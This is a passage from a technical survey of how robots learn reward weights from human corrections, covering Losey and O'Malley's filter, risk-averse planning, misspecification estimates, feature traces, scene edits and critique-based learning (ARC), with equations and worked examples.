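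### Choosing scenes that elicit informative corrections

Leaving the correction out of the covariance update has one advantage. The robot can work out how much it will learn from a scene before the person does anything. Losey and O'Malley therefore have it choose the scene E that will leave the smallest covariance matrix:

$$E = \arg\min_{E}\ \lVert P_{\text{new}}(E) \rVert_F$$

The size here is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The robot can change its own starting position or, if the teaching takes place in a simulator, move the laptop and the table. The QMDP approximation had prevented the robot from acting in order to learn. The filter lets it do so again, but only between motions and looking only one correction ahead.

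Good scenes have a large H, so a small change in preferences would change the feature counts a lot. If the laptop is far from the planned path, small corrections don't change its count, and the robot learns nothing about the laptop. In Losey and O'Malley's examples, a robot that is equally unsure about both objects starts from a point between them, while one that already understands the laptop starts closer to the table.

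Repeating the same correction in the same scene teaches the robot almost nothing new. In the two-object example above, the norm after the first push is 1.02. A second push in the same scene would lower it only to 1.01, and no number of further pushes there could bring it below 1. The scene with the laptop alone lowers it to 0.72.

Losey and O'Malley tested the filter in simulation on 48 scenes with different starting, laptop and table positions. The simulated person corrected only the waypoint furthest from its proper place, moving it towards that place, which violated the filter's noise model. One robot used the basic update and another used the filter, both in random scenes. A third used the filter and chose its own scenes. The first two ran 100 times each, and the third ran once because it always chooses the same scenes.

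Both robots with the filter reduced their estimation error and regret faster than the robot with the basic update. Choosing scenes helped most when the robot started with one weight nearly right (0.9, where the true value was 1) and had no information about the other. The basic update's learning rate matched the filter's average gain at each step, so the filter's advantage came from treating the features differently from one another, not from a better overall rate. However, the experiment had no human participants, only a simulated person with one kind of bias.

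#### Scene choice since the filter

Work from 2026 supports the idea of choosing scenes, but mostly with comparisons instead of corrections. In *CRED*, Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) draw possible weights from the robot's belief and plan the best trajectory for each. They then search for the object positions in which a choice between two of these trajectories would reduce the uncertainty most. This calculation is manageable because a comparison has only two possible answers. A person could push the robot in infinitely many ways, and Losey and O'Malley can handle this only because their covariance does not depend on which push the person gives.

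Twenty-five people answered six comparisons per task with each method. On a cluttered table, the reward learned by the method that chose its scenes had a median correlation of 0.97 with the assigned reward. The median was 0.75 for a method that showed random motions in random scenes and 0.51 for one that kept to a single scene, though the difference between 0.97 and 0.75 was not significant. The methods also generated trajectories differently, so simulations give a cleaner test of scene choice. In the simulations, removing scene choice lowered accuracy or slowed learning in all three tasks.

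In Ngui and colleagues' method, the person can also move objects in the scene while the robot repeats the same motion, until that motion is acceptable. When a harmless cup stood next to the laptop, none of the four models they tested could learn from corrections of the robot alone that it should avoid the laptop. One model learned roughly the right region to avoid from edits that moved the laptop away. The researchers made all the edits themselves, so it is unclear whether other people would think to move the right object.

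A small variance can also lead the robot away from the questions it most needs to ask. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) point out that people neglect some features when teaching a task, which leaves the robot with a misleading belief about those features. Losey and O'Malley's filter can be misled in the same way, because it counts a correction as evidence about every feature it could have changed, including those the person was not thinking about.

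Merker and colleagues fit a Gaussian to the belief and then edit it. They keep the mean and covariance for features the person taught well, flatten the distribution for neglected features, and hold the weight near zero for features that a language model labels irrelevant. The robot then chooses comparisons by expected information, so it now asks about the neglected features. It also tells the person which features to focus on. In simulation, the edited prior did up to 30.8% better than the standard one when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, the edited prior and the robot's explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and they worked better together.

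They began with demonstrations, but the same edit would work on a belief learned from corrections. Its drawback is that it sets the covariance between the groups of features to zero. If the robot in the two-object example declared the table neglected, it would lose its record that the owner minds at least one of the two objects.

Even large uncertainty can be harmless. If every route to the owner crosses the table, the robot has no reason to ask about the table. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) therefore has the robot ask about situations where a mistake could lose a lot of reward. The method draws many reward functions from the robot's belief and computes how much the current policy would lose under each one, compared with the best policy for that reward. The robot asks for help in the situation where a high percentile of these losses is greatest.

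In simulated grid worlds with 48 features, this reduced losses faster than asking where the robot was least sure what to do. It also lets the robot stop asking once the largest of these losses falls below a preset limit. A limit on the Frobenius norm would not have the same meaning, because the norm weights unimportant features as heavily as important ones.

### Caution after teaching ends

Once the owner stops correcting, nobody is there to catch a mistake. Losey and O'Malley then use the covariance to make the robot careful. The robot lists the mean estimate together with weights one standard deviation away from it in either direction. More exactly, it adds and subtracts each column of the square root of P, so k features give a list Γ of 2k + 1 candidates. A risk-averse robot picks the trajectory whose worst reward across the list is highest:

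$$\xi = \arg\max_{\xi}\ \min_{\gamma \in \Gamma}\ \gamma \cdot \Phi(\xi)$$

Caution barely changes their example paths when the covariance is small. When the robot is sure about the laptop but not about the table, it keeps off the table. They do not measure how much this caution raises or lowers the reward.

Finding this trajectory is difficult for a robot arm, because trajectory optimisers already get stuck on poor solutions without a second optimisation inside the first. Losey and O'Malley therefore reverse the order. For each candidate, the robot finds the best reward any trajectory could get. It takes the candidate for which this best reward is lowest and plans as if those weights were true:

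$$\gamma = \arg\min_{\gamma \in \Gamma}\ \max_{\xi}\ \gamma \cdot \Phi(\xi)$$

The two versions can disagree. Take a simplified case with only two candidates, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and three routes:

| Feature counts of the route | Reward under (1, 0) | Reward under (0, 1) | Worst reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0.9) | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.6) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The original version chooses the third route, which earns 0.6 whichever candidate is right. The reversed version compares the best reward possible under each candidate, 1 and 0.9, and treats (0, 1) as the worse case. It then takes the second route, which earns nothing if (1, 0) is right. It misses the third route, the compromise, because that route is not the best for either candidate.

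A real list of candidates would also include the mean estimate, here (0.5, 0.5), and in this example the robot would then choose the compromise. But the problem can persist with the full list. Suppose the robot knows that the weight on length is −1, and it estimates the laptop and table weights at −0.5 each, with standard deviations of 0.5 and no covariance. One route crosses the laptop and has length 1.0, another crosses the table and has length 1.05, and a detour of length 1.7 crosses neither. The detour has the best worst-case reward, −1.7, compared with −2.0 for the laptop route and −2.05 for the table route. The reversed version instead settles on the candidate with a laptop weight of −1 and sends the coffee over the table, ignoring the uncertainty about the table weight.

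Even in the original version, each candidate on the list changes only one of the two weights, so none represents an owner who strongly minds both. Both versions also compare raw rewards, so a candidate can count as the worst case just because every route scores badly under it. Brown and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the best reward available under each sampled reward function.

### Grids, samples and shrinking sets

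A mean and a covariance are one of several ways to store what the robot does and does not know:

| Representation | Laptop known, table unknown | One of the two matters, unclear which | After a contradictory correction | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single estimate | No | No | Estimate moves | Very little |
| Mean and covariance | Yes | Partly, through the covariance | Estimate moves, variance still falls | Working out H |
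| Grid of candidates | Yes | Yes | Probability can spread out again | Size multiplies with each feature |
| Random samples | Yes | Yes | Probability can spread out again | Many reward evaluations per update |
| Shrinking set | Yes, as a long thin region | Partly, since the region stays in one piece | True weights may drop out | One convex optimisation per correction |

A Gaussian is a poor fit when the robot knows that the owner minds exactly one of the two objects but not which one. The plausible weights lie near (−1, 0) and (0, −1), but a Gaussian that covers both has its peak at (−0.5, −0.5), which describes someone who mildly minds both objects. A grid or a set of samples can represent the two possibilities separately.

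Grids work well for one or two unknowns, but five reward weights with 41 values each would need about 116 million candidates. Losey and colleagues' QMDP robot used the smallest possible grid, with the values 0 and 1 for one weight, and started with a 10% probability on the true value. Wang scores possible goals for the gripper on a grid of about 2,500 points spaced one centimetre apart. Wang averages the evidence from each comparison instead of adding it up, so the scores rank the goals but, unlike a proper belief, do not grow more decisive as evidence accumulates.

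The directional method of Jin and colleagues represents uncertainty as a region of possible weights and does not treat any point in the region as more likely than another. Half of all directions count as valid corrections, no matter how good the motion already is.

Each correction is guaranteed to remove at least 1/r of the region, which limits the number of corrections needed. With four features and weights that can be as large as 5, the region shrinks to the volume of a cube with sides of 0.2 after at most 55 corrections. However, a small volume does not mean that the robot has a precise estimate of every weight. In two dimensions, a strip 0.02 wide and 2 long has the same area as a square with sides of 0.2. A robot with such a region could have an almost exact estimate of the laptop weight and a very uncertain one of the table weight, yet the method would stop because its stopping rule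 uses the region's volume and ignores its shape.

Seventeen people tried the directional method in two computer games, in which they pressed keys to correct a simulated robot:

| | Directional method | Method that uses correction size |
|---|---|---|
| Arm reaches its target around an obstacle | 97.65% | 80.00% |
| Quadrotor flies through a gate and lands | 94% | 82% |
| Corrections per success, arm | 3.66 | 11.21 |
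| Corrections per success, quadrotor | 3.27 | 12.20 |

All four differences were significant, though the differences in success rate only barely (p = 0.031 and 0.032). The keyboard probably favoured the directional method, because the other method measured the size of a correction by how long the person held the key, which is an awkward way to express force. People needed far fewer corrections than the theoretical limits because a motion can be good enough long before the robot has estimated the weights precisely.

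A mistaken comparison, like a mistaken directional correction, has a permanent effect. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, prove that a single false answer removes the true reward function from the set. They therefore collect answers in batches and assume that some fraction of each batch may be wrong. With batches of ten and an assumed error rate of 20%, a reward function stays in the set if it agrees with at least eight answers. The set shrinks more slowly as a result, and a batch with three false answers can still remove the true reward function. Jin and colleagues' method of averaging several corrections also protects against mistakes, but only if the average points the right way.

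A set can, however, reveal a contradiction that would go unnoticed in the Kalman filter's updates. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024) also uses directional corrections to cut down a region of possible weights, and it includes a way to detect when learning has failed because the initial region did not contain the right weights.

### Checking the robot's confidence

A robot is calibrated if the things it gives a 90% probability turn out to be true about 90% of the time. Losey and O'Malley report errors and regret but do not test calibration. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) offers a similar guarantee, but for actions. It applies conformal prediction to a vision-language model that is used to judge which possible actions suit a task. The method scores the model on examples with known answers and uses the scores to set a cut-off, which determines how many actions to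 keep in a set. With 50 examples and an allowed error rate of 10%, the cut-off is the score at the 92nd percentile. New sets then contain the right action at least 90% of the time, provided that new tasks resemble the examples.

The same procedure would need examples of people whose true reward weights are known, and these exist only in experiments that assign people an objective. However, real corrections could test the filter's prediction, before each correction, that the difference between the corrected and planned feature counts will have covariance H(P + M)Hᵀ + N. If people's corrections regularly differed from the plan by much more than this covariance implies, the robot would be overconfident, and a designer could see this without knowing anybody's true weights. Nobody seems to have published such a check for people pushing a robot arm.

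## When no known feature explains the correction

A covariance matrix describes how unsure the robot is about each reward weight, assuming that some set of weights is right. Suppose the robot's only feature is the cup's distance from the table, and the owner twists the gripper to turn a tilted cup upright, which also lowers the cup slightly. No weight on distance from the table can represent the owner's wish for an upright cup, but because the cup is now lower, the standard update makes the robot keep closer to the table.

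A full belief over the weights has the same problem, because Bayes' rule only compares the available weights. Suppose the twist has a probability of one in a thousand if the owner wants the cup near the table, and one in ten thousand if the owner doesn't care. A robot that started with even odds is now 91% sure that the owner wants the cup near the table, although both hypotheses make the twist very unlikely. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) therefore separates doubt about which hypothesis is correct from doubt about whether any of them is. If none is correct, the robot's reward is misspecified.

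More feedback can make a robot perform worse when its reward model lacks a relevant feature. Mehta and Losey simulated 500 people who each gave one demonstration and ten comparisons to a robot that used Bayesian inference to learn a weighted sum of features. The robot learned well when it had all three relevant features, but when one was missing, its regret rose as it received more comparisons, because it treated them as evidence about the two features it had.

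### Estimating confidence from wasted effort

Bobu and colleagues infer β, the reliability in the Boltzmann model, from the person's feedback instead of fixing it. If a person's behaviour looks almost random under every set of weights the robot can represent, the robot probably lacks the feature that would explain it, so a low β means low confidence in the features.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* extends the method and does this directly for demonstrations. The robot keeps a joint belief over 19 weight vectors and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. The vectors all have norm 1, because otherwise smaller weights could offset a larger β. When β is close to zero, every trajectory is about equally probable under any weights. A demonstration that only a low β can explain therefore leaves the belief about the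 weights almost unchanged.

That calculation is too slow during a push, so the robot uses a shortcut. It assumes that the person first decides which feature counts they want, then looks for an easy push that achieves them. All pushes that lead to the same counts earn the same reward apart from the effort they take. The weights therefore cancel out, and the robot can estimate β from effort alone. Let u_h be the actual push and u_h* the gentlest push that would have produced the same feature counts. Laplace's method gives

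$$P(u_h \mid \Phi(\xi_h), \beta) \propto \beta^{k/2}\, e^{-\beta\lambda\left(\lVert u_h \rVert^2 - \lVert u_h^* \rVert^2\right)}$$

where k is the number of components in the push, such as one torque per joint, and λ is the price of effort. Taking the logarithm and setting its derivative to zero gives the most probable value:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u_h \rVert^2 - \lVert u_h^* \rVert^2\right)}$$

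The bracketed term measures wasted effort. In a simplified example, λ is 1 and a push has two components, one that lowers the cup and one that twists it. The robot's only feature is distance from the table, so all twisting counts as waste.

| What the owner does | Lowering | Twisting | Effort of actual push | Effort of gentlest push | Estimated β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers the cup | 4 | 0.5 | 16.25 | 16 | 4 |
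| Turns the cup upright | 1 | 4 | 17 | 1 | 0.06 |

The value 0.06 is hard to interpret by itself, because it depends on λ and on how people usually push. Bobu and colleagues therefore calibrate β̂ on recorded pushes for which they know whether the robot had the relevant feature. They fit one distribution of β̂ to the explained pushes and another to the unexplained ones, then use Bayes' rule to convert a new β̂ into the probability w that the push was explained.

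The update is the usual one, scaled by a factor p between 0 and 1:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\, p\, \Delta\Phi, \qquad p = \frac{w\, e^{\theta_{\text{new}} \cdot \Delta\Phi}}{w\, e^{\theta_{\text{new}} \cdot \Delta\Phi} + (1-w)\, N(\Delta\Phi)}$$

Here N is a bell curve centred on zero, which represents the assumption that an unexplained push changes the known features only by accident. θ_new appears on both sides of the equation, so the robot solves it numerically.

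If β̂ is high, w and p are close to 1 and the robot learns as before. If β̂ is low, p is close to 0 and the weights hardly change. With α at 0.5, a push that changes the table count by 0.4 would normally change the weight by 0.2, but with p at 0.1 the weight changes by only 0.02. The designer has to choose the width of the bell curve carefully, because if the curve is extremely wide or extremely narrow, p goes to 1 and the robot learns from every correction.

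People often disturb several features at once, so the robot estimates β separately for each one. If the robot in the example also had a feature for tilt, the push that turns the cup upright would have a β̂ of 1 for tilt but still only 0.06 for distance from the table. The method can therefore also give less weight to side effects on features the robot knows, without assuming, as the one-feature rule does, that the person intended only one change.

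### Recorded pushes and a user study

Bobu and colleagues tested the estimate by asking 12 people to push a JACO arm once per motion as it carried a cup. Participants corrected the cup's distance from the table, its distance from their body or its orientation. The arm did not learn during these trials. Afterwards, the researchers computed β̂ as if the robot had known different subsets of the features, so the same push could count as explained in one analysis and unexplained in another.

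β̂ was significantly higher for explained pushes (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). For unexplained pushes it stayed close to zero, but these pushes still changed the known feature counts by a noticeable amount, which the standard update would have learned from. The test compares averages. It does not show how often the robot would misjudge a single push, and the explained pushes had a wide range of β̂ values because some people pushed much more efficiently than others.

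Another 12 people then corrected the arm while it was learning, with the standard update and with the scaled one. The robot carried the cup too high in two tasks and at the wrong angle in the other two. It had the feature participants needed to correct in only one task of each pair. As in the earlier studies, participants saw the desired motion first.

| Measure | Robot has the feature | Robot lacks the feature |
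|---|---|---|
| Regret, measured in feature counts | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) | Lower with scaled update (p = 0.001) |
| Total distance the weights moved | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) | Shorter with scaled update (p = 0.0025) |

Participants also reported less unintended learning with the scaled update (p = 0.0046), but they did not rate the robot significantly better at understanding them (p = 0.46) or doing the task (p = 0.348). These ratings fit what the method can do, since a robot that lacks a feature for tilt will avoid learning the wrong lesson about the table but will still carry the next cup at the same bad angle. While its owner is teaching it, the robot behaves much like an arm under impedance control.

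The robot can respond to a low β by reducing the update. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* also suggests that it could stop and ask for clarification when β is low for every set of weights.

### Clumsy push or missing feature?

One push cannot show whether the owner was clumsy or the robot is missing a feature. In the effort table above, an owner who meant to lower the cup by one unit, but whose wrist slipped and added four units of twist, would produce the same numbers as an owner who turned the cup upright. The estimate measures inefficiency, which clumsiness and a missing feature both cause.

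Tests with demonstrations show mistakes in both directions. Twelve people guided the arm from a shelf down to a table, past a laptop. The robot had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When participants tried to keep the cup near the table, their demonstrations looked poor even though the robot had a feature for that goal. The best motion under that feature drops straight to the table and then slides along it, but most people lowered the cup gradually. The robot could not single out a weighting from one such demonstration, but it identified the right one from all 12 together.

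The robot made the opposite mistake when participants tried to keep the cup away from their bodies, a goal it had no feature for. From one starting position, β was low for every set of weights, as it should be. From another, some of the paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that these participants cared about the laptop. Neither a low nor a high β therefore proves whether the robot has the right feature.

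Varied feedback helps, because a wrong explanation that fits one motion is less likely to fit many. But it does not help with errors that people make consistently. If the owner always pulls the arm towards their body, the robot cannot tell whether it is missing a feature or has a bad model of how people push, a limitation the paper acknowledges.

How much the confusion matters depends on what the robot does next. If it ignores a clumsy push, the owner has to push again. Teaching the robot a new feature takes the owner much more effort, so the robot should have stronger evidence before asking for those lessons.

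*Robots That Know What to Ask* looks for that evidence in the variation between demonstrations. If a person's demonstrations all keep the cup upright but pass the laptop at very different distances, the person either does not care about the laptop or was not attending to it. The robot names the feature and asks for new demonstrations that take it into account. In a study with 12 people and a real Franka arm, these demonstrations improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward got worse by 0.018 when the robot asked for more demonstrations without explanation, and by 0.016 when it first showed what it had learned. The gain is small, and the researchers ensured that the robot always named the right feature. The robot can only ask about features it already has, so this approach would not help with the tilted cup unless it had a feature for tilt.

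### Tracing the missing feature

One correction contains too little information to identify the missing feature. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (FERL), Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021) have the robot ask the person to teach the feature more directly through a feature trace, in which the person moves the arm from a position where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach distance from a laptop, they start with the gripper above the laptop and move it away until they are comfortable with the distance. To teach tilt, they start with the cup upside down and turn it upright.

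A neural network φ_ψ learns to give each state a feature value between 0 and 1. The training treats pairs of states as comparisons under the Boltzmann model:

$$P(s \succ s') = \frac{e^{\phi_\psi(s)}}{e^{\phi_\psi(s)} + e^{\phi_\psi(s')}}$$

Every state in a trace should have a higher value than the states that come after it. That alone would allow one trace to run from 1 to 0.6 and another from 0.4 to 0, so the method also assumes that all traces start at about the same value and end at about the same value. The network minimises

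$$L(\psi) = -\sum_{s \text{ before } s'} \log P(s \succ s') \;-\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{s \sim s'} \log\big[P(s \succ s')\,P(s' \succ s)\big]$$

where s ∼ s′ means that both states are starts of traces or both are ends. The second sum is smallest when the two values are equal.

A few traces provide a lot of training data. Ten traces of the average length, 39 states, contain 7,410 ordered pairs. They give only 90 pairs of matching starts or ends, so Bobu and colleagues repeat these pairs and give them extra weight. For features that are awkward to trace from the highest value to the lowest, people can rate the start and end of the trace themselves.

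The robot asks for traces when β falls below a threshold. After training, it adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero and goes back to the push it could not explain. Suppose turning the cup upright reduced the new tilt count by 3. With α at 0.5, the tilt weight goes from 0 to −1.5. The robot uses the one-feature rule, and the new feature normally changes most, so the weight on distance from the table does not change. The robot learns what tilt is from the traces, then learns from the original push that the owner wants less of it.

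#### What people managed to teach

An expert first taught a real JACO arm six features, including cup orientation, distance from a laptop and a personal-space feature that penalised being in front of a person more than being beside them. Bobu and colleagues compared the learned features with the true ones at 10,000 states across the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace. Errors were much smaller than for an untrained network and fell with more traces. The hardest feature penalised passing between two objects. The network learned only its general shape when given 27 position measurements as input, but recovered the detail when given only the nine relevant ones.

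Irrelevant measurements also made it hard for the network to learn from positions and orientations together, so the main experiments used whichever of the two suited the feature. An automatic method for choosing between them was right about 85% of the time. With FERL, the designer does not have to write the feature by hand, but may still have to choose which measurements the robot learns it from.

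Bobu and colleagues compared FERL with deep inverse reinforcement learning, in which a network learns the reward from complete demonstrations. In three tasks with one feature missing, FERL's reward was closer to the true one regardless of how much data the two methods received (F(1,595) = 335.5, p < 0.0001). FERL also produced better planned motions on 100 random pairs of starts and goals.

Twelve people with technical backgrounds then taught three features in a simulator, using ten traces per feature. Their features were much better than random and not significantly worse than an expert's (p = 0.0964). Combining these features with an expert's corrections still produced more accurate rewards than deep inverse reinforcement learning did from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm.

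However, participants knew which feature to teach and did not give the original corrections, so the study did not test the whole sequence, in which an owner pushes the arm, the robot notices that no known feature explains the push, and the owner works out which feature to trace. Tilt is easy to trace, but Bobu and colleagues point out that people may not know how to trace something as abstract as comfort. Words may work better for such features. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a language model judges whether the robot's features capture a spoken correction and, if they do not, writes a new feature in code.

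### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

A feature trace can be as ambiguous as a push, because moving the arm away from a laptop also moves it away from a cup beside it. The scene edits of Ngui and colleagues, whose method is called FERRET, reduce this ambiguity by keeping the robot's motion fixed while the person moves an object. Suppose the planned path passes 10 centimetres from both objects:

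| | Arm to laptop | Arm to cup | Path length, speed and posture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 cm | 10 cm | As planned |
| Person moves the arm | 30 cm | 30 cm | Changed |
| Person moves the laptop | 30 cm | 10 cm | As planned |

The edit leaves the robot's motion and its distance from the cup unchanged, so neither can explain why the scene has become acceptable. The edit is still ambiguous, because it also puts the laptop further from the cup. An owner who did not mind the arm but worried about the cup spilling on the laptop might make the same edit.

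FERRET trains on edits with FERL's assumption that the feature gets weaker along each trace, but it needs a different network. FERL's network receives too little information about the scene to learn from moved objects. FERRET's relational model describes each object by its type, its attributes and its position relative to the gripper, so moving the laptop left looks the same as moving the gripper right. Two graph models instead work out the relations themselves, including those between objects. Ngui and colleagues compared all three with FERL in three scenarios:

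| What the robot should learn | Result with arm traces | Result with scene edits |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | All four models learned it, though one graph model needed more traces | The relational model learned it, the graph models avoided too wide an area, and FERL found only small areas above the laptop |
| Avoid the laptop but not the cup beside it | All four models failed | The relational model came close, the graph models avoided too wide an area, and FERL failed |
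| Avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup | The graph models made almost no error with a closed cup, while FERL treated both cups alike | No edits in this scenario |

The second scenario gives the clearest support for scene edits. The third tests the models, not the edits. It used arm traces with an open cup and an equal number with a closed cup to indicate no preference.

Ngui and colleagues made all the traces themselves, so the results apply to well-chosen ones. The method so far learns only the feature, not how much it matters to the person. They suggest that the point at which a person stops moving an object could show this, but they leave that idea and a user study for future work. They collect traces in extended reality, which avoids putting a real laptop under a cup of coffee. Scene edits would not help with the tilted cup, because no rearrangement of the table would make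 its angle acceptable. People would still need to correct the arm for preferences about the motion itself.

### Learning a reward without given features

Mehta and Losey avoid the search for missing features by training a neural network to score states directly. The network learns to score the corrected part of a motion, ξ_c, above the part it replaced, ξ_r, as well as above altered versions of itself, ξ̂_c:

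$$L = -\log\frac{e^{R(\xi_c)}}{e^{R(\xi_c)} + e^{R(\xi_r)}} \;-\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{e^{R(\xi_c)}}{e^{R(\xi_c)} + e^{R(\hat\xi_c)}}\right]$$

The first term assumes only that the correction was an improvement. The second assumes that the correction was also better than its close neighbours, which is a stronger assumption to make about a person pushing a heavy arm, but it gives the robot many training comparisons from one correction. Demonstrations and pairwise comparisons have similar losses, and the robot adds all the losses together.

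Fifteen people each taught a Franka arm one of three tasks: carrying a cup near the table, staying away from the user, or scooping and pouring. Each person gave two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons. The method had lower regret than all three other methods without given features when the robot had to stay away from the user, and lower regret than two of the three on each of the other tasks. Teaching and training together took about ten minutes.

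Mehta and Losey then compared their method with FERL and with coactive learning, using simulated people and a real UR10 arm. Each method received one demonstration and 19 corrections, and FERL also received ten traces for every missing feature. Each task had two relevant features, the goal and one other:

| Features the robot has | Near the table | Away from the laptop | Cup upright |
|---|---|---|---|
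| Both | No significant difference | Worse than FERL, similar to coactive learning | Worse than both |
| Goal only | Better than FERL, similar to coactive learning | Better than both | Better than both |
| Neither | Better than both | Better than both | Better than both |

The flexible model does worse when the features are right, because it has to learn how to use them, but better when they are incomplete, even against a method that receives extra lessons. The two studies used different deep methods and different tests, which may explain why this result seems to contradict FERL's advantage over deep inverse reinforcement learning. Mehta and Losey measured regret on the task they were teaching, while Bobu and colleagues also checked the reward at states across the arm's whole reach. A reward learned from scratch could do well on the first test and still be wrong in places where nobody has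 corrected the robot. Twenty rounds of feedback are also far more than the one or two pushes that can be enough to adjust the weight on a known feature.

The flexible model also lacks an explicit belief about the weights. Mehta and Losey train three networks on the same feedback and treat disagreement between them as uncertainty, which the robot can use to choose informative comparisons. But the networks can agree by chance in situations outside their training data. Their disagreement does not identify a feature either, so the robot could not tell its owner that it is sure about the laptop and unsure about the table. The learned motion is not guaranteed to be safe around people unless the designer limits where and how fast the arm may move.

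A flexible reward model also makes misspecification harder to notice. A robot with one feature soon receives a push that its feature cannot explain, but a large network can fit some reward to almost any single correction, so β would stay high even when the reward was wrong. The misfit would show only after many varied corrections. The network can still be misspecified, because it can only use the information in its inputs. If the inputs record where the cup is but not whether it is open, no amount of feedback will teach the robot to take the long way round the laptop only when the coffee could spill.

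## Critiques that mark behaviour as good or bad

Someone who cannot reach the robot's arm, or cannot guide it well, can usually still recognise a bad motion. They can watch the robot carry the cup, cut the motion into segments and label each one good or bad. The coffee robot's owner might cut the motion where the cup reaches the laptop and where it leaves, then label the middle segment bad and the other two good. This can also be done remotely, and Cui and Niekum (2018), in *Active Reward Learning from Critiques*, suggest that a robot in difficulty could contact a call centre for this kind of help.

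People gave robots and programs similar critiques before anyone used the labels to infer a reward. In Argall, Browning and Veloso's *Learning by Demonstration with Critique from a Human Teacher* (2007), a person demonstrates a task and then critiques the robot's attempt. The critiques directly adjust the robot's policy, a nearest-neighbour rule that looks up the most similar situation in its data.

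*Reinforcement Learning Via Practice and Critique Advice* (Judah, Roy and colleagues, 2010) let people scroll through recorded battles in the strategy game Wargus and mark any available action as good or bad. The game already supplied a reward, based on damage dealt and received, so the labels only helped the program find a good policy. When the program learned from labels alone, nine of ten users trained it to win with at least 50 hit points left. Reinforcement learning without labels had not reached that level after 500 practice battles. When the program also practised between critiques, only six users reached it, probably because most gave nearly twice as many labels when they did not have to wait. Some users also got frustrated when the policy did not seem to reflect their advice after practice.

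Unlike the previous two methods, Cui and Niekum's ARC estimates what the person wants. It treats the labels as evidence about a hidden reward function, which the robot can then use to plan motions that nobody has labelled.

### From labels to a belief about rewards

ARC interprets "good" as meaning that an action is one of the best available in its situation, and "bad" as meaning that it is not. For an action a in state s, the probabilities of the two labels under a candidate reward function R are

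$$P(\text{good} \mid s, a, R) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_R(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q_R(s,a')}}, \qquad P(\text{bad} \mid s, a, R) = 1 - P(\text{good} \mid s, a, R)$$

As before, Q_R is the long-term reward of an action and β is the person's reliability. Every action in a segment gets the segment's label, so cutting an eight-step motion in two places produces eight labels. The robot multiplies the labels' probabilities.

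Suppose the cup has reached the edge of the laptop, and the robot can carry it across, take it round or wait. A careful owner's reward gives these actions Q values of 0, 2 and 1, while a hurried owner's gives them 2, 1 and 0. With β at 1 and even odds on the two owners, the model gives these results:

| Action | P(good), careful owner | P(good), hurried owner | P(careful) after "good" | P(careful) after "bad" | Expected information (bits) |
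|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the laptop | 9% | 67% | 12% | 73% | 0.28 |
| Go round it | 67% | 24% | 73% | 31% | 0.13 |
| Wait | 24% | 9% | 73% | 45% | 0.03 |

If the robot crosses the laptop, the probability that the owner labels this bad is 91% under the careful reward and 33% under the hurried one. By Bayes' rule, a "bad" label therefore raises the probability that the owner is careful from 50% to 0.91/(0.91 + 0.33), or 73%. A "good" label would change the belief more, because it is very unlikely under the careful reward.

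### Two equally good ways round

The formula works less well when several actions are equally good. Suppose the cup can pass the laptop on the left or the right, the owner likes both equally, and crossing the laptop is much worse. The probabilities of a "good" label must add up to one across the actions, so each side gets at most one half, however reliable the owner is. Even with the owner's true reward, the model therefore predicts a "bad" label for the left route at least half the time, although a reliable owner would never label it "bad".

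As a result, calling the left route bad is only weak evidence against a reward that rates it joint best. If the alternative is a reward under which only the right route is good, the "bad" label raises that alternative's probability from 50% to 67%. If the first reward instead rated four routes equally good, the alternative's probability would rise to only 57%.

"Good" labels have the opposite problem. A reward under which only the left route is good gives a "good" label there a probability near one, while a reward under which both routes are good gives it a probability of one half. If the robot goes left at ten similar places and the owner approves each time, the model favours the left-only reward by 1,024 to 1, although both rewards should have predicted those labels equally well. A single "good" label on a right-hand route would correct the mistake, but a robot this certain expects to learn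 very little from going right.

Judah and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the user has a set of equally good actions in mind. Labels give evidence about which actions belong to the set, and an unlabelled action has even odds of belonging. If labels contain no mistakes, the program looks for the policy π that maximises

$$\sum_s \log\big(1 + \pi(\text{good actions} \mid s) - \pi(\text{bad actions} \mid s)\big)$$

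If the user marks both sides good, the policy can divide its choices between them in any proportion without lowering its score. A reward learner could similarly give each action its own probability of being good, based on how much worse it is than the best action.

### Choosing the next motion to show

ARC stores its belief as a set of sampled reward functions. It starts with a random one, changes it slightly and works out the best policy for the new version. If the new version explains the labels better, ARC accepts it. Otherwise, ARC accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio of its posterior probability to the old version's. This is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). It needs only ratios, so ARC doesn't have to compute the belief's normalising constant. Neighbouring samples are similar, so ARC uses only every twentieth.

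The robot uses these samples to choose which motion the person should critique next. For each action, it computes how far each possible label would move the belief, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new belief and the old one. It then weights the two results by how likely each label is:

$$G(s,a) = P(\text{good})\, D_{KL}(b_{\text{good}} \,\|\, b) + P(\text{bad})\, D_{KL}(b_{\text{bad}} \,\|\, b)$$

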